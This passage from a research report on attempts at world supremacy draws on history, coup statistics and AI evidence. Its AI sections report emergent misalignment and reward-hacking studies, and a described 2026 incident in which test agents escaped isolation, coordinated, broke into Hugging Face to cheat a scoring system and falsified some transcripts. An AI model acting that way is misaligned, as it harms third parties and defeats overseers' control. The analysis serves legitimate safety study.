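The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan at the end of December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the Security Council would have had to act on the report and the Soviet Union had a veto there. Talks continued without progress until after the Soviets had their own bomb.

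An agreement was probably never close. According to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*, Stalin had a bomb programme by early 1943. In late 1945 and early 1946, revelations about Soviet spying also made it politically harder for President Truman to argue for sharing control. Different terms might have helped, but neither government trusted the other enough to depend on it for survival.

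The Baruch Plan failed as an attempt at world government. It left several independent powers in place and killed nobody, although the dispute over it may have deepened suspicion between them. If the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted and obeyed it, they might have avoided most of the nuclear arms race. The international authority it proposed still wouldn't have been a singleton, because it would have had no control over taxes, territory or ordinary armies. A half-successful plan might have been more dangerous than none. If one country had secretly kept its bombs while the rest gave theirs up, it would have gained a new nuclear monopoly.

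### The League of Nations and the United Nations

Bostrom points out that both organisations grew directly out of world wars, and that another catastrophe could likewise speed up the creation of a singleton. But even after tens of millions of deaths, governments gave the two organisations only limited powers.

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, had no army, and its council generally needed unanimity to act. The United States never joined. When the League condemned Japan's seizure of Manchuria, Japan left. Members imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935 but still allowed the sale of oil, which the invasion depended on. The League failed to prevent the Second World War and dissolved itself in 1946.

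The UN's founders gave its Security Council the power to order sanctions or military action, and all members must obey. But each of the five permanent members can veto the Council's decisions, so it can't act against any of them or a state that one of them chooses to protect. Under the UN Charter, countries were also supposed to make troops available to the Council by special agreement. No country has ever concluded such an agreement, so the UN has to ask countries to volunteer troops each time it needs them.

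These limits stop the UN from solving the hardest coordination problems, but they also make it unlikely to cause a near miss. An organisation that can't order an attack on a great power is unlikely to start a world war in the name of peace. If the UN breaks down, people will still have their own governments, courts and armies. The League's collapse did much less harm than the fall of a world government would have. Some governments may have rearmed too slowly in the 1930s because they trusted the League, but the Depression and memories of the previous war probably mattered more. Limited institutions can also do a lot of good. The World Health Organization, a UN agency, led the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980.

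### Napoleon and the Axis

At his peak, around 1811, Napoleon ruled France, the Low Countries and parts of Germany and Italy, and most other rulers on the European mainland were his relatives, clients or reluctant allies. His bid for supremacy in Europe lasted from 1803 to 1815 and killed an estimated 3.5 million to 6 million people, roughly half a percent of the world's population. He never overcame the British navy, and in 1812 he lost most of an army of about 600,000 men in Russia. Five coalitions failed to defeat France before another took Paris in 1814.

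The order that followed was fairly good by the standards of the time. The victors left France intact and met regularly to settle disputes, and no two great powers fought each other again until the Crimean War began in 1853. A French victory might have ended the fighting sooner and spread more modern laws, but it would have meant censorship, heavy conscription and rule by one family. It is unclear whether Europe would have been better off. An early French defeat, such as at Austerlitz in 1805, would probably have saved millions of lives, although it might not have produced such a careful peace.

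The Axis powers came closer to world supremacy, and their bid did far more damage. In 1942 Germany and its allies held most of Europe from the Atlantic to the Volga, while Japan held much of eastern China, South-East Asia and the western Pacific. The war killed perhaps 70 to 85 million people, about 3% of humanity. But Germany and Japan fought largely separate wars and never acted as a single agent. Neither could reach the factories of the United States, whose economy was larger than both of theirs combined. If they had won, they would probably have formed two empires that soon became rivals.

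For most people, a German victory would have been even worse than the war. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, and they planned to kill, expel or enslave tens of millions of Slavs. The best outcome by far would have been for Germany's bid to fail early. If France had forced German troops out of the Rhineland in 1936, when Germany was still weak, Hitler might have lost power before he could start a larger war. This is uncertain, but there is a strong case that opposing him earlier would have prevented much of the harm.

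The outcome after 1945 was mixed. West Germany and Japan became rich democracies, and most of their neighbours recovered economically within a decade or so. But Eastern Europe went from German occupation to Soviet domination, and the victors were soon in a nuclear standoff. Recovery from another contested bid might be much harder, because nuclear weapons were used only in the last days of the Second World War and could be used far more in the next such conflict.

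Wars over supremacy are common in modern history. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. Even if these were a random sample, the true rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The count also depends on which rivalries the researchers chose to include, and many of the rising powers wanted much less than supremacy. Three of the four peaceful cases came after 1900, including the Cold War, so the risk of war between countries with nuclear weapons may be lower than the older cases suggest.

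### How often rivals stop a bid

The defeats of Napoleon and Hitler fit a popular balance-of-power theory that when one state threatens to dominate the others, they join forces against it, so lasting domination is rare. If the theory were true everywhere, any attempt to win world supremacy by force would probably end as a plain failure or a contested bid.

The theory is based mostly on modern Europe, however. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected eight studies of earlier or non-European systems of states, including ancient India, China and the Middle East. They concluded that this evidence contradicted much of the conventional wisdom. A related article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), found that outside modern Europe, lopsided distributions of power were about as common as balanced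 ones. Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and summarised his view in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009). He thinks the strong versions of the theory are untenable, though a weak one might be worth keeping.

Ancient China is an exception. The state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC, after repeatedly breaking up alliances against it with bribes and separate deals. Each of its neighbours hoped another would do the fighting. Qin then ruled nearly all of the Chinese world for only fifteen years before rebellions destroyed it. Several years of civil war followed, and the victors founded the Han dynasty, which lasted about four centuries with one interruption. On a regional scale, this resembles a short-lived singleton whose collapse led to a more durable one, although Qin's subjects depended on it far less than people would depend on a modern world government.

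Over the last five hundred years, states often formed coalitions against a dominant land power in Europe but much less often against a dominant sea power in the wider world, according to Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). Coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated, and states were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers mainly want access to markets, so other great powers have less reason to fear for their territory. A bidder for world supremacy that offered trade and left borders alone might therefore face little resistance until it was too strong to stop easily.

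## What follows failed and successful coups

Attempts to take over the world are too rare to support statistics, but small groups have tried to seize control of a single country hundreds of times since 1945. Coups therefore provide the best statistical evidence on what happens when such an attempt fails, succeeds or stalls halfway. They are only an analogy, because even a successful coup leaves nearly two hundred other governments in place.

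### How many coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They merged fourteen earlier lists into 2,141 possible events and checked them against news reports and other records. They excluded rebellions, popular protests, foreign invasions, rumours and plots that nobody acted on. This left 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

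The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a larger registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. That means 54% of attempts succeeded, or 41% if conspiracies count as failures. The success rate among everyone who starts plotting is probably lower still, because many plots must be abandoned unnoticed. But governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests, which is one reason Powell and Thyne leave conspiracies out.

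These totals are still being revised. The Cline Center added 94 events in January 2025 and 67 more in February 2026, most of them from other researchers' lists, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced that they would substantially revise their own data.

The success rate of about half may not apply to an attempt to take over the world. Plotters risk their lives, so they usually wait for a good moment, and the rate covers only attempts that somebody thought worth that risk. Under the seven-day rule, a junta that falls after a month also counts as a success. Powell and Thyne also exclude "self-coups", in which a sitting ruler seizes powers the constitution denies him. If a state or company turned an existing lead into supremacy, that might be more like a self-coup than a barracks revolt.

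### Why most coups kill few people

Powell and Thyne report that most coup attempts are bloodless, even though both sides are armed. Singh's *Seizing Power* offers an explanation based on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends mainly on what the others do. Officers may have political preferences, but above all they don't want to end up on the losing side.

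Suppose an officer prefers the government to the rebels. He values being on the winning side at 10 if the government wins and 0 if the rebels win, and being on the losing side at −100 in either case. If the rebels' chance of winning is *p*, joining them is worth −100(1 − *p*) to him, and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. He joins the rebels once *p* is above about 52%. His preference for the government barely moves this threshold from 50%, because it is small compared with the penalty for being on the losing side.

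Plotters can therefore win by making victory look inevitable. They may seize the radio station and announce that the army has joined them before most of it has. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review of the book in Australian Outlook. High-ranking plotters succeed more often, presumably in part because other officers find their claims easier to believe.

A coup led by senior officials can still fail. Singh devotes a chapter to the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. Formally, they commanded nearly every armed man in the country. But they left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free to rally opposition, and state television showed him standing on a tank. Their claim to be in control soon looked doubtful, and the coup collapsed after three days. Three protesters died in Moscow.

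If officers all expect the same side to win, the other side loses its supporters and there is little reason to fight. The danger of fighting arises when each faction believes it is winning, or when nobody can tell who is. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground find it hard to judge whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

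Niger has had both a successful coup and a failed one. In July 2023 presidential guards detained President Mohamed Bazoum. According to Janes, a defence intelligence company, a government adviser put the balance of power the next morning at "50–50". The army command then backed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed, and there was little fighting. In August 2026 soldiers rose against the resulting junta. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) reported that this time the two sides exchanged gunfire overnight. State media, cited in DW's *Niger's defense ministry says soldiers attempted mutiny* (2026), said dozens of rebels had been killed or arrested.

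A stalled attempt can be much worse, as it was in Sudan. In April 2023 a paramilitary force attacked the army. VOA's *By The Numbers* notes that Powell and Thyne's data classify this as an attempted coup. Neither side collapsed, and the war that followed lasted for years and drove more than ten million people from their homes.

The 2023 coup in Niger suggests that an even balance of strength need not lead to bloodshed if one side gives way quickly. Disagreement about who is stronger would therefore be especially dangerous in a contested bid to build a singleton. Soldiers in a coup can see tanks in the street and hear who controls the radio, but rival states would find it much harder to compare their AI systems, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

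### What happens afterwards

In *Deterring threats and settling scores*, Curtice and Arnon studied coups from 1980 to 2015. They found that respect for physical integrity rights, which include freedom from torture and political killing, was lower after both failed and successful coups, but that retaliation lasted longer after failed ones. They attribute the difference to rulers not knowing whom to target. A ruler who survives a coup may know who led it but not who promised to help.

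Rulers also purge rivals after a coup. Koga's *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* uses data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. She found strong evidence that purges become more likely after a coup, whether it fails or brings a new dictator to power, because the remaining elites are temporarily less able to organise against the dictator. In *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, Easton and Siverson (2018) found some evidence for their argument that severe purges help leaders who survive a failed coup stay in office longer.

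The shift in power can be large. Political scientists have scored how far dictators personally control the security forces and the ruling party, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 1946 and 2010, the average score rose by 0.009 in years without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in years when the dictator survived one. Muammar Gaddafi, for example, shared power in Libya with a council of twelve officers until some of them backed a failed coup in 1975. He then cut the council to five members, abolished it two years later, and gave sensitive army posts to men from his own tribe.

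A failed bid for world supremacy might strengthen its intended victim in the same way. A government that survived one could demand emergency powers, seize its rivals' computing centres and claim that only its own supremacy would prevent another attempt.

Derpanopoulos et al. (2016) found that successful coups sometimes lead to democracy but more often to a new authoritarian regime and more violence by the state. But Thyne and Powell argued in an article published the same year that even failed coups can promote democracy, because a shaken ruler may share power to keep his job. A later review of African cases suggested that this effect may come from false positives in the data, and that a failed coup may simply push a country further in the direction it was already going.

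Repression after a coup also depends on who overthrows whom. *Differences matter*, which covers 1960 to 2010, found that respect for physical integrity rights fell when undemocratic regimes replaced democratic ones, although the effect faded over time. New civilian-led autocracies were more repressive in their first year than military ones. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov found that in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920, repression rose most when a coup removed a left-wing government. They argue that unions and similar organisations can bring that government's supporters onto the streets, so the new rulers have more resistance to crush.

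Coups can start civil wars or help end them. Powell and Thyne suggest that a coup sparked the conflict in Afghanistan in 1978, whereas the 1953 coup in Colombia led to peace and a power-sharing agreement between the two main parties. The wars are hard to count because datasets of coups and armed conflicts overlap. Powell and Thyne identified 38 events in a leading list of armed conflicts that they think are better described as coups. A researcher who didn't notice this could conclude that coups cause civil wars when the same event had been counted as both.

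### Why failed and successful coups are hard to compare

Comparing countries after failed coups with countries after successful ones doesn't isolate the effect of failing, because the attempts that fail are different from the start. Junior officers lead more of them, and those officers may act because the army is already divided.

Failed coups can appear to raise the risk of civil war even when failure has no effect. Suppose generals and junior officers each launch 100 coups, and the generals succeed 70 times and the junior officers 30 times. Suppose also that civil war follows 5% of the generals' attempts and 20% of the junior officers' attempts, whether or not they succeed. Junior officers then account for 70 of the 100 failures but only 30 of the 100 successes. War therefore follows about 15.5 of the failures and 9.5 of the successes, so failure appears to raise the risk by more than half.

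Civil war can also lead to coups. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, reports that coup attempts are about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime, and that nearly one in four attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. Some of the bloodshed after a coup would therefore have happened without it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the same ruler's scores for personal control before and after an attempt. In the three years before a failed coup, the predicted score was flat or falling slightly, which makes it less likely that the ruler was already gaining power. The score then rose from 0.37 at the time of the coup to 0.50 two years later. This is fairly good evidence that surviving a coup helps dictators concentrate power. It doesn't show whether the country would have been better off if the coup had succeeded, because nobody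 can observe what the plotters would have done.

These studies are also hard to use as a test of near misses because most of them sort coups only into failures and successes. A mutiny that loyal troops crush within hours goes into the same category as the attack that began Sudan's war, although in this report's terms the mutiny is closer to a plain failure and the attack to a contested bid. An average over all failed coups could therefore hide a few disasters among many minor incidents.

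### Whether the middle is the most dangerous place

Latin America's history fits the idea that a country is safest from coups at either extreme, democracy or dictatorship. *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) describes how some countries escaped repeated coups. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay negotiated their way to electoral government. Incumbents in Mexico and Nicaragua instead purged the security forces, bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships. Both routes ended the chronic instability, but they were very different for the people living there.

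*Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (Hegre et al., 2001) found a similar pattern for civil wars in data from 1816 to 1992. Countries between democracy and autocracy had more civil wars than countries near either end. A recent change of regime also raised the risk, but these in-between countries remained more prone to civil war even after their regimes had had time to settle. The usual explanation is that a half-open regime represses people enough to anger them but not enough to stop them organising. A harsh dictatorship prevents organisation, while a full democracy gives people a peaceful way to change the government.

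If this pattern held for the whole world, partial control might be more violent than either a balance among several powers or a complete victory. The dominant power would give its rivals good reason to resist, and they would still be able to.

James Vreeland challenged the finding in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (2008). Hegre and colleagues had measured regimes with the Polity index, which adds up scores for several features of a political system and runs from −10 for the strictest autocracy to 10 for the fullest democracy. Two of those features concern political participation, and both include a "factional" category for countries where political competition is intense, hostile and often violent. The coding rules mentioned civil war as a possible sign of factional competition. Countries in this category tend to land in the middle of the scale, so the index partly measured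 the violence it was supposed to explain.

Vreeland rebuilt the index without those two features, using only how a country chooses its chief executive and what limits the executive's power. The link between the middle of the scale and civil war disappeared. This seriously weakens the original finding, but it doesn't prove that half-open regimes are safe. Factional politics may itself be dangerous, and later work with other measures has given mixed results.

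The same objection applies to the four kinds of near miss. A contested bid is defined as one in which the bidder can do vast damage, so it is unsurprising that contested bids are destructive. For a fair test, researchers would need to classify bids by something measurable beforehand, such as the bidder's share of military power, and then check whether the death toll peaks in the middle of the range. The coup studies described above don't do this, and there have been far too few world-scale bids for such a test. For now, the claim that the middle is worst rests more on the theory of why weaker bidders fight longer than on these statistics.

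### What a national coup has that a world takeover might lack

During a coup, foreign governments can mediate, cut off aid, shelter refugees or send troops. They don't always improve matters. Russian soldiers helped Niger's junta survive in 2026, and foreign weapons have prolonged many civil wars. But foreign governments can remove a ruler whom his own people cannot. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, and he spent most of his remaining years in Saudi Arabia. An offer of exile can persuade a losing ruler to stop fighting, but the loser of a struggle for the whole world might have nowhere to go.

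National coups are also easier to undo than a world takeover would be. Niger had four successful coups between its independence in 1960 and 2023, and according to Janes the military returned the government to civilian control every time. Later elections, foreign pressure or another coup may correct a bad outcome within a few years. A world takeover might rule out all three, so the modest long-term damage from many national coups is weak evidence that a world takeover would do as little. A world takeover may also kill more people, because the low death tolls of national coups depend on officers who would rather change sides than fight, and AI might let a few people seize power without any officers.

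## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

No AI system has come close to ruling anything, and researchers can't stage a world takeover to study it. The evidence comes from AIs that researchers trained badly on purpose and from cases where companies accidentally lost control of an AI. These cases help with only two smaller questions: whether a small error in an AI's aims can make it do the opposite of what its makers wanted, and what happens when AI agents exceed their authority and somebody has to stop them.

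### The sign error of 2019

A real training run went wrong in much the same way as Tomasik's SignFlip, in which an AI maximises the negative of human values. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a piece of text in a chosen style, such as a cheerful one. People picked the best of four possible continuations. According to the accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers used these choices to train a second model to predict human judgements, and then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that this model scored highly.

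A model trained only to get high ratings from the second model may drift into strange language, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from GPT-2's normal writing. GPT-2 was supposed to maximise *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the predicted human rating, *d* is the distance from normal writing and *β* is the weight of the penalty.

Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Negating the whole formula would give −*r* + *βd*, which rewards the model for abandoning normal language and usually produces gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for that term and left −*r* − *βd*, so GPT-2 was trained to produce the worst-rated text that still read like natural English. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The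 researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

Two details support Tomasik's worry. The bug left the model fluent, which made its output far worse than gibberish. And by telling labellers what to avoid, the researchers had also defined what the lowest-rated text would be. But the second model had learned only how people rate short passages of text, which is a very small part of human values. GPT-2 could only write, and the researchers could train it again. We can also learn little from a single accident about how often such bugs occur, because nobody has counted the training runs that went well.

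A more ordinary error occurred in the same project when the researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise articles and told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The labellers preferred the copied summaries, but the researchers didn't. This small mistake in the aim led to dull summaries, not to the opposite of what the researchers wanted. A singleton with a similar error would be more likely to waste the future than to cause widespread torment.

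### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and co-authors found that a narrow change in training could make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaved well, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The model then sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

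Most of the effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seemed to matter more than the code itself.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance. The 6% is probably the fairer figure. A second AI scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that nonsense wouldn't count.

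Later experiments produced the effect in many other models and with other training data, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. For twelve of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no effect, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the change. But models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways. For example, training on insecure code tends to make models seek control or violate privacy, while training on bad advice tends to make them recommend harmful things directly.

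Other replications in 2026 were less clear. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, but training on the security-course version led to 4.5% to 8.0%, so the difference Betley's team had found was missing or reversed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the same model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. It seemed to recover after 40 good examples and then to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

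In a related result, Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks, meaning they got high scores by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of doing the tasks, also became misaligned elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with models it could download and train itself. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that these models usually learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned in other ways. One small model gave misaligned responses 71% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but only 4.4% of the time on questions from Betley's study. A much larger model given the same training became less misaligned on average.

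### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation for the spread is that the training examples serve as evidence about what kind of character the model is supposed to be. If those examples show it repeatedly supplying dangerous code to people who trust it, it starts to answer other questions as a malicious character would. Another is that some of the internal changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect everything else.

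Nadaf's experiments favour the first explanation. He had the model read identical words twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The pattern of differences was similar across four unrelated subjects and was present before any bad training. When he blocked this pattern throughout bad training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random part of the model's activity of the same size changed nothing. When he added the pattern to a model that had no bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, and all these results come from one model.

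*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a third explanation, that behaving badly in general is easier for a model to learn, and more stable, than behaving badly on one task only. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how they trained a model to look for a narrower solution. None of their good runs learned the task equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. This fits the third explanation, although they may have missed the right method. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation rests on different models and data.

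### How far this is from a singleton with reversed values

A model with emergent misalignment is very far from SignFlip. Most of its answers are still acceptable, and the bad ones, such as those that recommend crimes or praise dictators, sound like a human villain rather than an AI seeking the worst possible world. An AI that maximised the negative of human values would have to pursue that aim consistently and be able to carry it out.

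We also can't estimate from the experiments how likely such a reversal is. In Tomasik's calculation, *p* is the chance that an effort to make AI care about suffering accidentally does the reverse. A 6% rate of misaligned answers is not an estimate of *p*, because the researchers deliberately chose bad training data and counted answers rather than accidental reversals.

They do make one part of his argument more plausible. If a model represents good and bad character as two ends of the same internal scale, a fairly small push might move it from one end to the other. Whether alignment work adds to this risk depends on where the scale comes from. If alignment training creates it, then teaching an AI more about good behaviour also leaves more for an error to reverse, as Tomasik fears. If it comes from the human writing that models learn from, which is full of heroes and villains, it would exist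 even if nobody worked on alignment. Nadaf can't say which is right, because the model he studied had already been trained to be helpful and safe.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents exceeding their authority took place in July 2026. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but some escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data.

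On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and the independent testing organisation METR published its own findings. METR based these on six days that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

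The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without the break-in, but they believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had gone there to look for answers. METR concluded a month later that their main purpose was to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the proof was obtained, and the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

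The incident doesn't count as a near miss or even a plain failure in this report's sense, because the agents weren't seeking world power. METR found no sign that they wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake, and they lost interest in it partly because they learned so little from it about the scoring. But the incident does show that a large group of agents can form without anyone planning it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but thought it would help their peers.

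The damage was considerable for a company but tiny compared with a catastrophe. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, and took passwords, some private data and four private collections of code. They also used a customer's account at another, unnamed company and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

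### How the agents were discovered and stopped

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over a piece of shared software, so they shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they had identified. They resumed the security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

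OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, ended early on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July and announced three days later that somebody had broken in. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm.

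That alarm came from another break-in, this time at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the same shared software. Stopping the earlier agents had not removed what they had gained, and the same could be true after a failed bid for supremacy if the bidder's weapons or stolen secrets survive.

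OpenAI then paused much of this work. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it had shut down what it believed was every use of the family of research models most involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of other models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version it had missed. According to its August report, models can return to use only case by case, with tighter restrictions and monitoring. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

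Both accounts of the incident have weaknesses. OpenAI was investigating itself. METR took no payment and agreed on the questions with OpenAI beforehand, but OpenAI chose the period it could study and could remove confidential details. METR also had to rely heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and about 7% of these contained small falsifications by the agents. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR thinks a thorough inquiry would have to run the models involved and try to reproduce what they did. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers.

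### Whether people would learn from an early failed bid

The decision to resume testing on 7 July, which looks careless now, may reflect a common way of thinking. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a project. In one version the project succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck saved it. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both far above the one whose project failed. Dillon and Tinsley call the lucky outcome a "near miss", as is usual in accident prevention, but this report uses "close call" to avoid confusion.

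They also argue that people who know about earlier close calls take greater risks than people who don't. Someone who knows the odds may still feel safer because nothing bad happened last time.

An invented example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its safeguards are poor. Agents escape in 1% of tests if the safeguards are good and in 20% if they are poor, and half of all escapes do no harm, purely by luck. If agents escape in a test and do no harm, the company should raise its estimate that the safeguards are poor from 20% to about 83%. It should do the same after a harmful escape, because whether an escape does harm doesn't depend on the safeguards. But if the company records only that the test ended without harm, its estimate will fall to about 18%.

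People don't always make this mistake. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about a house, a cruise and an oil rig threatened by storms. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people take more risks when they see a close call as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more close calls when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

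These studies are about storms and spacecraft, which don't try to defeat safeguards. An AI caught trying to seize power might cause much more alarm than a spacecraft that landed safely by luck, because it would reveal intent as well as a weak safeguard. After the Hugging Face attack, one of METR's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. But OpenAI had resumed testing within days of the warnings in early July, and shut its models down only after another company had suffered public damage. If other developers behave the same way, an attempt that fails early and completely may do too little harm to make anyone stop.

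## What scenario studies and expert estimates say

The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't seeking world power, so the incident can't show how an attempt to gain it would end. Researchers have studied that question by writing scenarios or having people act them out, and a few have given numerical estimates of the outcomes. A scenario can show whether a chain of events is coherent and which decisions it depends on, but not how likely its ending is, because the writers chose it. Adding details to make a story more vivid also makes it less probable.

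### A national project that seeks unilateral control

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and think that building superintelligence soon would probably lead to human extinction. They based the scenarios partly on other people's proposals and used them to organise about 400 research questions.

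In the scenario closest to a bid for a singleton, the US government takes charge of domestic AI development and keeps chips, models and research secrets from rivals. It uses AI to speed up AI research until it has a superintelligence, which it uses to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then shut down every other AI project and perhaps make other countries accept a US-led international order. In the other three scenarios, governments mostly leave AI companies alone, hold each other back by threatening sabotage, or, as Barnett and Scher want, build the means to halt AI development worldwide.

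They rate each scenario on four dangers. Of the four scenarios, leaving the companies alone is the closest to not making a bid, and they think the danger of losing control to AI is high with or without a bid. A national project would lower the danger of misuse by terrorists and others from high to low, but would raise the dangers of war and harmful lock-in from medium to high. They based the ratings on their own analysis of the scenarios, and the ratings can't establish whether less misuse would be worth the greater risk of war.

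Barnett and Scher also list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order they would arise. The right-hand column below, added for this report, matches each failure to the closest outcome described earlier.

| How the project fails | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|
| China overtakes the United States | Plain failure, unless China then makes its own bid |
| Terrorists or rogue states use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe | None of them, since the harm comes from outside the bid |
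| Rivals go to war over the project or sabotage it | Contested bid |
| Chips run short or AI progress stalls | Plain failure |
| The AI escapes human control | Flawed singleton, if its aims are nearly right |
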